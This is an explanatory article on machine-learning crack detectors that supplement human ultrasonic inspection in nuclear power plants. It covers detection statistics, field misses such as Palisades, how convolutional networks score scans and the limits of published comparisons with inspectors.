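# Automated crack detection in nuclear power plants as a supplement to human inspection

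## What are nuclear plants inspected for, and how often do people miss cracks?

Automated crack detection in nuclear power plants uses trained machine-learning models, or detectors, to mark possible cracks in the data that plants collect when they examine their metal components. These periodic examinations, or in-service inspections, take place mostly during planned shutdowns (outages). Traditionally, qualified inspectors read all the data themselves. With a detector, they still decide what each signal is, but the software goes through the data before them or alongside them. In 2025 the Swedish utility Vattenfall used a detector at its Ringhals plant that was developed by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research organisation of the electric utilities. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an article in the institute's own *EPRI Journal*, describes this as the first AI application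 in a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval.

Whether automated crack detection is worth having depends partly on how often inspectors miss cracks without it. Decades of testing have produced estimates of this, but those for shallow cracks differ widely.

### Why components crack, and what protects the plant if an inspector misses one

Inspectors look for cracks, which grow mainly in the pipes, nozzles and tubes that hold the reactor's cooling water. Stress corrosion cracking requires a susceptible alloy, a steady pulling stress, such as welding leaves in the metal, and a corrosive environment, which hot reactor water provides. The cracks typically grow along the boundaries between the metal's grains. In pressurised water reactors, where the cooling water stays liquid under high pressure, they form in nickel-based alloys and start at surfaces in contact with the water. Plant builders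 used one of these alloys, Alloy 600, extensively. In the early 2000s, routine inspections at two plants found failures in a tube through a reactor's lid and in a main coolant weld, and regulators ordered expedited inspections of the nickel alloys, according to EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026).

Thermal fatigue can occur in pipes where hot and cold water mix. The inner surface repeatedly heats and cools while the metal beneath it stays at a steadier temperature. The surrounding metal resists the surface's expansion and contraction, and each cycle can lengthen a small crack slightly.

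Many of the hardest inspections are of dissimilar metal welds, which join two different alloys, such as a vessel's steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. A crack in such a weld can run around the pipe (circumferential) or along it (axial). Engineers worry more about circumferential cracks because one that grows far enough can sever the pipe, while an axial crack is more likely to end in a leak.

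Leaks can themselves cause serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had eaten the metal away. Two years earlier, the owner had seen rusty streams running down the lid, assumed that water was dripping from above and restarted the reactor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*.

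A missed crack does not usually lead to an accident, because other barriers remain, including design margin and leak detection. All materials contain flaws, many of them harmless, so engineers calculate how large a flaw a component can tolerate and set the rejection threshold accordingly. Under the principle of "leak before break", a crack through the wall of a tough pipe should leak enough for operators to notice and shut down well before the pipe ruptures. However, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not accept the standard form of that argument for pipes with an active cracking mechanism, and stress corrosion has appeared in some systems after they received leak-before-break approval. *Analysis of Empirical Probability of Detection Data for Dissimilar Metal Welds* (Meyer and Holmes, 2019) describes how the NRC and EPRI responded by building a computer code that calculates the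 probability of rupture, taking crack growth, leak detection and inspection into account.

If an inspection misses a crack, the last safeguard is the next inspection. A sensitivity study that Meyer and Holmes cite concluded that knowing the chance of finding large flaws matters more than knowing it for small ones, since a small flaw may go through several more examinations before it becomes dangerous. This is reassuring as long as each examination offers a new chance of finding the crack, which was not the case at the Palisades plant in Michigan, described below.

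### What the inspector sees

In ultrasonic testing, a probe on the surface sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal and picks up the echoes. A crack reflects sound, but so do the far wall, the edges of the weld and the coarse grains of the weld metal. The simplest display is a line with a peak for each echo, positioned by how long the sound took to return. If an encoder logs the probe's position, software can combine thousands of these lines into pictures of the metal from the side or from above. A phased-array probe has a row of small elements that fire at slightly different times to sweep the beam through many angles.

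Time-of-flight diffraction is a variant that uses one probe to send sound and another to receive it. The tips of a crack scatter a little sound in all directions, and the difference between arrival times gives the crack's depth. The inspector typically looks at a grey image of long bands, in which a crack tip shows as a small, faint arc. *Human Factors Aspects of Non-Destructive Testing in the Nuclear Power Context* (Enkvist, Edland and Svenson, 1999) attributes much of the poor accuracy in measuring crack depth to tip signals that barely rise above the background noise.

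Eddy current testing uses a coil carrying alternating current, whose changing magnetic field creates currents in the metal. A crack disturbs those currents, which changes a trace on the inspector's screen. The method is very sensitive but works mainly near the surface, except in thin tubes, where it covers the whole wall.

In remote video inspection, a camera mounted on a pole or small vehicle films surfaces inside the reactor, usually under water. The inspector looks for thin dark lines among scratches, deposits and weld ripples.

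In manual ultrasonic testing, the inspector moves the probe by hand and judges the signal on the spot, leaving no recording to review later. In encoded testing, a mechanism moves the probe and a computer stores all the data. Analysts can then review the recording away from the component as often as they like, without further radiation exposure. A typical use of encoded testing is inspecting upper head penetrations, the tubes that pass through the lid of a pressurised water reactor's vessel.

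### Probability of detection and false calls

The chance of finding a crack depends above all on its size, so engineers express the probability of detection as a curve. Nuclear studies usually measure size as the crack's depth divided by the thickness of the wall, written x. To obtain the curve, teams examine test blocks with known flaws, the organisers score every attempt as a hit or a miss, and statisticians fit a logistic function to the results:

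POD(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ − β₂x))

Here β₁ sets the height of the curve at zero depth, and β₂ sets how steeply it rises. For one set of trials that Meyer and Holmes analysed, β₁ = −2.71 and β₂ = 13.7. With these values, the probability of detection is 0.21 at x = 0.1, 0.51 at x = 0.2 and 0.94 at x = 0.4.

A false call is an unflawed place that the inspector reports as flawed. Test organisers count false calls per metre of sound material, λ, and then convert this rate into the probability of at least one false call in a stretch of length L, which is 1 − exp(−λL). This probability rises with L, even for the same inspector. An inspector who makes one false call every two metres has a false-call probability of about 5% for stretches of 100 mm and about 14% for stretches of 300 mm.

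Inspectors who report weaker signals miss fewer cracks but raise more false alarms. Suppose an inspector looks at 1,000 places, of which 10 contain a crack. If he reports only strong signals, he might find 7 of the cracks and raise false alarms at 1% of the sound places, or about 10. If he also reports weaker signals, he might find 9 cracks but raise false alarms at 5% of the sound places, or about 50. Finding the two extra cracks therefore brings about 40 more false alarms, each of which can mean a repeat scan, more radiation dose for the crew and delay to the outage. Enkvist and colleagues argued that the threshold for reporting a signal should depend on how serious each kind of error is, and that it should be low where accepting a cracked part is much the worse error, as in a reactor's cooling circuit.

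### How the industry came to test its inspectors

Before the late 1980s, American rules for ultrasonic inspection prescribed how to do the examination but did not require proof that it worked. Then boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel itself, began to develop stress corrosion cracks in their stainless steel piping, and inspections failed to find them reliably. Plants commonly discovered large circumferential cracks only when the pipes leaked, according to *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022). Trials in which several teams examined the same blocks also showed that inspections were unreliable. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2013) traces the reform to a meeting between the NRC and industry in October 1984. A task group then drafted rules for "performance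 demonstration", which required inspectors, procedures and equipment to find and measure flaws in realistic test pieces. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the rules in 1989 as Appendix VIII of its inspection code, the utilities funded EPRI to run the tests from 1991, and the first candidates qualified in 1994. Today's qualification process developed from these rules, including its blind trial, in which candidates do not know where the flaws are.

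### What the trials measured

The best public figures for human performance on dissimilar metal welds come from two international round-robin programmes, PINC (2007–2008) and PARENT (2012–2014), in which teams independently examined the same blocks. The NRC supported both. Ten teams in PINC and seven in PARENT used ultrasound to scan small-bore welds, with walls about 35 to 46 mm thick, from the outside. The seven PARENT teams used nine procedures between them. Nearly all teams had a qualified procedure, qualified personnel or both. Meyer and Holmes compared the results with EPRI's records of passed qualification examinations.

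| Crack depth (share of wall) | PINC, circumferential | PARENT, circumferential | Qualification, circumferential | PINC, axial | PARENT, axial | Qualification, axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

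In the round robins, experienced teams missed about half of the circumferential cracks that reached a fifth of the way through the wall (about 7 to 9 mm). The fitted curves reach 90% detection only at a depth of about 36% of the wall in PARENT and 49% in PINC. Axial cracks were harder to find, probably because the sound has to travel mostly or entirely through the weld metal to reach them.

Detection rates for shallow cracks are far higher in the qualification records than in the PINC and PARENT round robins, but there are good reasons to doubt the higher figures. The qualification figures in the table come only from passed examinations, which excludes the weakest performances. The tests are designed to decide whether a candidate meets a standard, and their data contain many more hits than misses. The analysts also left false calls out of the fit, whereas PINC and PARENT used them to anchor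 the curve at zero depth. However, the qualification data are about ten times as plentiful, with 1,675 attempts on circumferential flaws in this class of weld, against 150 in PINC and 183 in PARENT. For deep flaws, the qualification data mostly show lower detection rates than the round robins, with about 1 circumferential crack in 20 going unreported. Meyer and Holmes suggest using the more cautious data for each size of flaw, which means the round robins for small flaws and, except for axial flaws in small-bore welds, the qualification records for large ones.

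Access affects detection more than almost any other factor. Three PINC teams inspected from inside the pipe with eddy current probes, close to where the cracks start. For circumferential cracks only a tenth of the wall deep, their estimated probability of detection was 0.87, compared with 0.38 for inspections from the outside. A single figure for human performance would average over differences this large.

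The round-robin curves are also based on few flaws. *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections* (Meyer and Holmes, 2022) reports roughly 10 to 25 distinct circumferential flaws and no more than 10 axial ones, while a widely used military handbook recommends at least 60 flaws. The hundreds of observations come from many teams inspecting the same few cracks, and the PARENT analysts added some artificial data points to stabilize the fit. The broad shape of the curves is believable, but the probabilities they give are not reliable to two decimal places.

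False calls are even harder to compare. The fitted curves start at 0.23 in PINC and 0.06 in PARENT for a circumferential flaw of zero depth, meaning no flaw. These values depend partly on the hits and misses on real flaws, so they can't be read directly as false-call rates. The two programmes also used different stretch lengths to convert false calls into probabilities, which accounts for part of the gap between 0.23 and 0.06.

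Average detection probabilities do not show how much inspectors differ. A probability of 0.5 could mean that every team has an even chance of finding a given crack, or that half the teams always find it and the other half never do. The confidence bounds around the published curves do not distinguish these cases, because they describe uncertainty about the average. Older "mini-round robins" reviewed by Sanquist and colleagues showed considerable variation between examiners, and researchers who studied this variation in the 1980s could not trace it to any single human factor. The distinction matters a lot for estimating what a second reader adds, because a second person helps much less if both have trouble with the same cracks.

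### A miss in the field: North Anna, 2012

Inspectors are tested in reasonably comfortable laboratories, without the radiation, heat or time pressure of a plant outage. Meyer and Holmes expect these trials to overstate how well inspectors find cracks in plants, though they found too few field events to say by how much.

The best documented field case comes from Unit 1 of the North Anna plant in Virginia. (The Union of Concerned Scientists places it at Unit 2, but according to the technical investigations, it was Unit 1.) In early 2012, inspectors used manual ultrasonic testing on a dissimilar metal weld at the hot-leg inlet of a steam generator and reported no cracks. Workers then began machining the outer surface to prepare it for a reinforcing layer of weld metal, and water seeped out through two cracks that now ran through the remaining wall. Further ultrasonic tests brought the total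 to five axial stress corrosion cracks, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2012). Meyer and Holmes report that, before the machining, at least one of the cracks extended through an estimated 80% of the wall.

According to the PARENT curve for axial cracks in large-bore welds, inspectors would almost never miss a crack extending 80% of the way through the wall. But the curve is based on flaws no deeper than 36% of the wall, in test blocks little more than half as thick as a typical steam generator nozzle. The nozzle at North Anna also had a pronounced taper on the outside, and PNNL's *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2014) found that no test piece in the blind qualification programme had such a taper. The plant's owner had therefore arranged a site-specific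 qualification on open test pieces, whose flaws the candidates could know about in advance.

The review that Sanquist and colleagues summarise also found that the probes probably sent the sound to the inner wall at 30 degrees instead of the 40 the procedure called for, and nobody appears to have checked them on arrival. Modelling indicated that such probes had a limited ability to reveal cracks at the inner surface. The inspectors had also scanned as a team, which neither the code nor the qualification programme covered. EPRI, which published the work of an industry group set up in response, nevertheless described the examinations as performed according to Appendix VIII. It is accurate to call this a human miss, but a more alert person with the same probe might well have missed the cracks too.

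Inspectors at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa found stress corrosion cracks in a weld in 2007. Reviewers later saw signs of the cracks in data recorded in 1999 and 2005.

### Four miles of data

Automated crack detectors are most advanced for the reactor vessel's lid. Each lid has 60 to 80 penetrations, where tubes pass through it, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. If a tube or its weld cracks, reactor water can seep into the narrow gap between the tube and the lid. Crawford, Cinson and colleagues studied this leak path with ultrasound. During an inspection, a probe scans each tube from the inside, and the recordings go to analysts.

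EPRI Journal estimates that inspecting one lid produces the equivalent of four miles of ultrasonic data. A flaw, if there is one, may occupy one or two lines of the display, about a quarter of an inch of those four miles, or roughly one part in a million. The journal cites a PNNL estimate that reading all the data for one penetration takes about 90 minutes. At that rate, one analyst would need 90 to 120 hours to read the data for a whole lid, so plants run shifts around the clock while the reactor stands idle. EPRI has an interest in presenting this as a job for software, but NRC researchers describe the long shifts and night work similarly.

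In 2013, reviewers of inspection recordings from the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina noticed a 0.26-inch (6.6 mm) indication that analysts had missed the year before. According to the root cause analysis, the indication was hard to detect and there was little the plant could have done directly to prevent the miss. The NRC's inspectors were more critical and pointed to cramped quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long hours.

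In November 2018, workers at Palisades saw a leak on the lid. The crack that caused it had been growing for years, and analysts had missed it in eight inspections between 2007 and 2018. If each reading had had an independent 50% chance of missing the crack, the chance of eight misses in a row would have been 1 in 256. The crack was presumably small at first, so some of the early misses may be excusable, but the readings were far from independent. The analysts' training had concentrated on cracks at the outer surface of the tube, and they mistook the signal at the inner surface for a harmless feature of the tube's shape. They also compared each inspection's data only with the previous set, so they never saw how much the signal had grown. Neither plant had arranged for a second analyst to read the data independently.

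Measured error rates for this task are lacking. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) searched for human-factors studies of people reading encoded data, found none, and turned to radiology as the closest comparison. Early studies there found that experienced radiologists missed 30% of abnormal chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 2% of normal ones. The often-quoted error rate of 3.5 to 4% reflects similar performance but is calculated over all images, most of which are normal. An even larger share of the data from a reactor lid is normal, so the overall error rate would be very low even if analysts missed every crack. In one later classification of radiologists' errors, 42% were findings the reader did not see, and 6% came from relying on an earlier report, as happened at Palisades.

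Sanquist and Harrison also interviewed seven specialists from the inspection vendors, too few for statistics but from three of the four main firms that do encoded examinations in the United States. Most wanted a quiet room of their own for analysis. One restarted a data set whenever somebody interrupted him. At one vendor, two analysts routinely read the same data without seeing each other's results until both have finished, and Sanquist and Harrison recommend the practice more widely. A second reading of the data for a complete lid would take another 90 to 120 hours of analysts' time during the outage.

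## How does a learned detector find a crack in ultrasonic data?

A detector looks for cracks by sorting images. Software turns the recorded echoes into pictures of the metal and passes them, piece by piece, through a neural network, which gives each piece a score. Any piece that scores above a set threshold goes to the inspector. In a 2022 technical brief, *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections*, EPRI expected its detector to process a data file in less than a minute.

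Early analysis software flagged every echo stronger than a fixed limit. Inspectors did far better in difficult welds, where the metal's grains also return strong echoes. Part of their skill is noticing how a signal changes as the probe moves, which is hard to write down as a rule. In the 1990s researchers tried small neural networks that took hand-picked measurements as input. One system from 1996 reduced each echo trace to 24 numbers. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues write in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) that such results were hard to extend to new cases. Their own detector is one of a later generation that learns useful features from the images during training.

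### From echoes to images

The scan used for that detector was made with a phased-array probe, which sent sound into a steel pipe at 45 degrees while the pipe turned beneath it. The equipment stored a trace of the echoes every 0.21 mm. *Non Destructive Testing* (2026) calls such a trace an A-scan. The scan held 454 A-scans of 5,058 samples each, or about 2.3 million numbers covering 95 mm of weld.

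A-scans laid side by side, with echo strength shown as brightness, form a side view of the metal called a B-scan. Virkkunen and colleagues trimmed each trace to the part around the weld, which left an image of 454 by 454 points, and then shrank it to 256 by 256. They also subtracted the average brightness and divided by the standard deviation, so that a slightly stronger recording would not look like a different kind of weld. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) found that classification accuracy fell sharply when training and test images had not been prepared in the same way.

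In this case, one image covered the whole scan. For a longer component, the software divides the data into windows and scores each separately. A very small window may contain only part of a crack's signal, while a large one leaves the inspector a wide area to search.

### How the network scores an image

A learned detector is usually a convolutional neural network, a type that researchers developed for photographs. It uses filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The software places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the image.

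A filter with three weights, −1, 2 and −1, illustrates the effect. Over a stretch of uniform brightness, such as 3, 3, 3, the weighted sum is −3 + 6 − 3 = 0. Over a narrow bright spot, such as 1, 5, 1, it is −1 + 10 − 1 = 8. The filter responds to narrow bright spots but not to uniform backgrounds, however bright. Because the same weights are applied across the whole image, the response is the same wherever the spot lies.

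A real network has many filters, arranged in layers. The first layer might pick out short edges and spots, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as arcs. Between these layers, pooling layers keep only the strongest response in each small area, which shrinks the image and makes the exact position of a signal less important. Virkkunen and colleagues based their network on VGG16, an established design for classifying photographs. They added a pooling layer at the front, matched to the wavelength of the sound, to replace the rapid oscillation of each echo with a smooth outline of its strength. The last layer combines the results into a single score between 0 and 1.

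Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them using images that people have already labelled as cracked or sound. A loss function measures how wrong each score is. For a yes-or-no decision, the common choice is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the image contains a crack and 0 if it does not, p is the score, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a cracked image scores 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it scores 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

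A network with enough weights can fit accidental details of its training images and then do badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Developers therefore check it on a separate validation set during training and on an unseen test set at the end. They can then freeze the model so that the same data always produces the same scores.

### Setting the threshold

A person has to decide how high the network's score must be before the software flags a window. Suppose the network scores twelve windows. The four that contain cracks score 0.97, 0.88, 0.55 and 0.25. The eight without cracks score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02.

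| Threshold | Cracked windows flagged | Cracked windows missed | Sound windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold completely separates the cracked windows from the uncracked ones, because one uncracked window scores higher than two of the cracked ones. Only a better network could separate them. If the inspector reviews only the flagged windows, nobody will check a cracked window that the network misses, so a low threshold makes sense despite the extra false flags.

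Two versions of Box, a commercial detector made by Trueflaw, show a similar trade-off between missed flaws and false calls. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both on mock-ups of dissimilar metal welds. The version received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, but fewer than half of the indications counted were real flaws. The version received in June found every flaw but made more false calls. It used a new model, so the change may be due as much to retraining as to a lower threshold. The sample is also small, so the 95% bounds on the first version's detection rate run from 81% to 99%.

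### Flagged regions and boxes

A detector can flag a short stretch of the scan that contains something suspicious, without marking where in the stretch it lies, or it can give more detail by drawing a box around each indication. EPRI prefers boxes in principle but considers flagged regions sufficient for some inspections. It chose flagged regions for reactor heads and boxes for dissimilar metal welds.

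A detector that draws boxes takes more work to train than one that flags regions, mainly because of the labelling. Someone has to mark the edges of every indication, rather than only record whether each window contains a flaw, and the network must be more complex. Dissimilar metal welds add to this work because inspectors scan them with beams at many angles, and the same flaw can appear in several channels. EPRI's detector searches each channel, merges related responses and lists the indications in a table beside a plan view of the weld. The inspector can then select an indication and see how it looks in each channel.

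Boxes are also harder to score in a test. In one of Elen and colleagues' examples, Box reported a single thermal fatigue crack four times, probably because it had picked up several echoes from the crack. They counted one report as a detection and discarded the other three. The detector would have looked worse if they had counted the extra reports as false calls, and better if they had counted them as detections. Published false-call rates for this kind of detector therefore depend partly on the scoring rules.

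### The two signatures of a crack in a reactor head

For the tubes in a reactor's lid, EPRI trained its detector on two patterns in time-of-flight diffraction images. The lateral wave is the first sound to reach the receiving element because it takes the shortest route, just beneath the tube's inner surface. It appears on the screen as a continuous band.

The first pattern is the arc from a crack tip, whose echo takes a longer route. If the sending and receiving elements are a distance 2s apart, the tip lies at depth d, and the probe is a distance x to one side of it, the arrival times are roughly

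lateral wave: t = 2s / c

crack tip: t = 2√(s² + d² + x²) / c

where c is the speed of sound and the scan runs at right angles to the line between the elements. Take s = 6 mm, d = 5 mm and c = 5.9 mm per microsecond. The lateral wave arrives after 2.0 microseconds. The tip echo arrives after 2.6 microseconds when the probe is directly over the tip, and after 3.1 when it is 5 mm to either side. As the probe passes, the echo therefore traces an arc, and the top of the arc gives the depth of the tip.

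The second pattern is a break in the lateral wave. A crack that opens at the inner surface crosses that wave's path, so the band fades or dips. A crack that starts at the outer surface usually leaves the band intact and shows only the arc. A detector trained on arcs alone could miss shallow inner-surface cracks, whose arcs are close enough to the lateral wave to merge with it. The signal that analysts misread at Palisades also came from the inner surface.

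EPRI's training data came from retired reactor heads, inspections of new heads before service, and mock-ups. All the flaws in this data were axial, so the developers created circumferential ones by computer, using the virtual flaws described below. EPRI reports that the detector then flagged every flawed region in a large set of test-piece data, including those with circumferential flaws, though this was the developer's own trial.

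### Why real cracks are scarce, and how virtual flaws replace them

A network for photographs can train on millions of examples, but plants find few cracks, and parts that contain them are hard to obtain and may be radioactive. Mock-ups with realistic flaws are expensive, take a long time to make and usually suit only one type of inspection. Flaws can also be simulated, but Watson (2026) notes in *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* that simulation can be slow and costly too, and is not always fully realistic. He says that validating tools such as these detectors can require up to several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data.

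Simple machined flaws can sometimes replace cracks in training data. Sun and colleagues found that a network trained on saw cuts could recognise other flaws when the signal was not complicated by factors such as inspecting through the weld. But saw cuts lack the branching, rough faces of many real cracks.

To make a virtual flaw, developers scan a test piece with a known crack and compare the signal, point by point, with the signal from an undamaged area nearby. The difference is the crack's signal. They can remove it, which leaves a clean background, and add it back at another position or to a scan of another piece. They can also weaken it or change the crack's apparent length and depth. A single crack can therefore appear in thousands of images, each with different grain noise around it.

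Copying can leave traces, such as a faint seam where two recordings meet. A network might learn to find the seam instead of the crack, and so detect virtual flaws but miss real ones. Virkkunen and colleagues guarded against this by also copying recordings of unflawed metal from one place to another and labelling the results as unflawed, so that a seam was no longer evidence of a crack.

Such precautions do not help with kinds of crack that nobody has recorded. Virkkunen and colleagues simulated smaller cracks mainly by scaling down the signals of larger ones, assuming that signal strength matters most for detection. A real small crack may also differ from a large one in shape. The method varies the background, position and signal strength much more convincingly than it varies the cracks themselves.

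EPRI is also working on networks that generate entirely synthetic ultrasonic data. According to Watson, EPRI's earlier models produced signals from corrosion and machined notches, and the 2026 project targets the same kinds of flaw. Realistic signals from cracks in welds would be harder to generate.

### The 2019 comparison with human inspectors

Virkkunen and colleagues published what they believed to be the first direct comparison between inspectors and a learned detector. Their test piece was a weld in a pipe made of austenitic stainless steel, whose grain structure makes the signal noisy. Trueflaw had made three thermal fatigue cracks near the root of the weld, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The team used only the beam angle that showed the cracks most clearly. Trueflaw's virtual-flaw software generated 20,000 images for training and validation from this one scan.

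Training ran for 100 rounds of 10,000 images. In a few attempts the network learned nothing, so the team restarted training with different random weights. The final network correctly classified every image in its validation set and in a further set it had not processed before.

The team then generated 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, and gave them to the network and to three experienced inspectors from VTT, the Finnish research centre. The inspectors could practise on similar images beforehand.

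| Reader | Crack size at which detection reaches 90% (mm) | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Detector | 0.9 | 0 |

Inspector 2's reported 917 false calls average more than four per image, so either this person marked almost every disturbance or the number is a misprint. The detector found all 86 cracks, so there were no misses from which to estimate a detection curve, and its 0.9 mm figure is the size of the smallest crack it found. To make the calculation work, the team added 30 artificial misses of zero-size cracks to every reader's results, which slightly improved the inspectors' figures.

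On this basis, Virkkunen and colleagues called the network's performance "superhuman". That was true on these images, since the network found smaller cracks and made fewer false calls than any of the inspectors, who worked from the same information in a blind test. But the size of its lead depends on which people it is compared with. In an earlier experiment with similar images, nine people on an advanced ultrasonic course took the same kind of test. Most of them reached 90% detection at between 1 and 2.5 mm with fewer than 30 false calls. The best reached it at 1 mm with fewer than 20, only slightly behind the network's 0.9 mm.

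The larger problem is that all the cracked images, in training and in the test, came from the same three cracks. Although the 200 test images were new, the test measured how well the network recognised familiar cracks at new strengths and positions. The inspectors had practised on the same cracks too, but a network can exploit such repetition across thousands of examples. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that a standard for measuring probability of detection calls for 30 cracks. They did not expect the network to work on other cracks without further training.

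The conditions also differed from those of an inspection. The inspectors viewed isolated images on a web page and could adjust the signal's brightness, but they saw only one beam angle, whereas in a plant they would normally have others to compare. Cracks appeared in 43% of the images, while an analyst reading data from a reactor head may go for hours without seeing one. The frequent cracks may have improved the inspectors' results, since attention tends to fade when there is nothing to find.

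The detector made no false calls on 114 flaw-free images, but its true false-call rate could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 windows would produce about 260 false calls.

Trueflaw contributed the first version of the network and the virtual flaws, and it now sells Box, so it had a commercial interest in the result. However, the team published its code and training data, so others can check the work.

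### A second design, for Canadian fuel channels

*Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (Hammad, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) uses a large set of real inspection files, recorded at several CANDU stations between 2013 and 2018, together with the flaws that analysts had found in them. A CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, holds its fuel in 380 to 480 channels, each with a pressure tube that inspectors scan from the inside. The inspection head turns as it moves along the tube and records about 18,000 echo traces per millimetre. In a typical file, fewer than 1 trace in 400 showed a flaw.

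They grouped the traces into windows of 100, each covering 1 mm of the tube's length and 2 degrees of its circumference, and kept only the part of each trace around the main echo. From 181 files they assembled 60,000 windows, using 50,000 for training and 10,000 to check the result. They made sure a quarter of the windows contained flaws, because with the natural proportion a network could score almost perfectly by labeling every window sound.

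The network had two convolutional layers followed by six ordinary ones, and about 9 million weights. On the 10,000 check windows, it flagged 91.2% of the flawed ones and passed 93.7% of the sound ones. Neither figure would be good enough on its own. The 18 complete files that Hammad and colleagues kept for the final test contained 151,090 windows, nearly all of them sound. With a 6.3% error rate on sound windows, the network would wrongly flag about 9,500 of them.

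Two features of the design make up for this. After the network flags a window, a conventional program estimates the depth of the flaw from the arrival times of the echoes and removes the flag if the depth is below 0.09 mm. Analysts record flaws from 0.1 mm, so the margin allows for small measurement errors. Most flaws also extend over several windows, so an analyst can find the whole flaw if the detector flags just one of its windows. In all 18 files, the detector flagged at least part of every flaw the analysts had recorded. Hammad and colleagues gave no total for false flags in these files, but in the five examples they showed, most were shallow flaws just under the recording limit.

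These tests used complete scans with real flaws, so they were more realistic than the 2019 comparison. However, the flaws were wear marks and corrosion, whose depth can be read directly from the arrival time of a strong surface echo. A crack may return only a faint signal from its tip. The analysts' records also served as the correct answers, so a detector could match the analysts but got no credit for finding a flaw they had missed.

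### Newer detectors and estimates of uncertainty

Both designs have since been superseded. Current detectors handle several beam angles and more complicated components, and some are now used in plants. The results for Box come from one of these newer products. EPRI has also built a first model for the core shroud and core barrel, the large steel cylinders around a reactor's fuel. Seuaciuc-Osorio (2025), in *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis*, rated the model's detection as good but wanted it to better distinguish small flaws from echoes caused by the component's shape.

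Other researchers are trying to reduce the need for examples of cracks. An anomaly detector learns what one class of data looks like, usually sound metal, and flags anything different. Elen and colleagues compared this approach with a conventional network, training both on a plate with saw cuts and testing them on a pipe section with saw cuts and fatigue cracks. The conventional network flagged 262 of 270 flawed images and no sound ones. The anomaly detector missed only one flawed image but flagged 183 of 327 sound ones, so an inspector would still have to read more than half of the sound data. A third method grouped the images by similarity, without any labels, and separated flawed and sound images perfectly, though on only one specimen.

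Some newer networks give more detailed output. *Flaw sizing with plane wave imaging (PWI)* (Sorger, Virkkunen and Söderholm, 2025) describes two networks trained to mark the individual points of an image that belong to a flaw signal. From these points, the software picks out the echo of the deepest crack tip, as an inspector would, and uses it to measure the crack in a reactor pressure vessel. One of the networks is based on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Both allowed accurate sizing despite noisy data, but the paper presents the work as a proof of concept.

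These methods are hard to rank because developers mostly test them on their own data. *Machine learning for ultrasonic nondestructive examination of welding defects*, a systematic review from two American national laboratories, therefore called for common data sets.

A score of 0.6 might come from a faint but familiar echo or from a signal unlike anything in the training data, and the score alone does not show which. One way to tell these apart is to use a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Suppose five networks score one window at 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and another at 0.10, 0.15, 0.81, 0.95 and 0.99. The average is 0.60 both times, but the second set of scores varies so widely that its average means little. A less demanding method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times on the same image, with a different random part of the network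 switched off each time. The spread of the results again measures the uncertainty.

*Uncertainty quantification for deep learning in ultrasonic crack characterization* applied both methods to measuring cracks in pipes, using networks trained on simulated images. A related paper, *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning applied to ultrasonic inline pipe inspection*, sets out two tests for uncertainty estimates. The first is calibration, which means that errors should be larger where the stated uncertainty is larger. The second is whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. The networks had trained on cracks that break the surface, so the researchers tested them on drilled holes and on simulated cracks buried in the metal. *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for ultrasonic damage identification in composite structures* (Lu, Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2024) compared three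 further variants, but for detecting layers coming apart in composites, a very different problem from finding cracks in nuclear welds.

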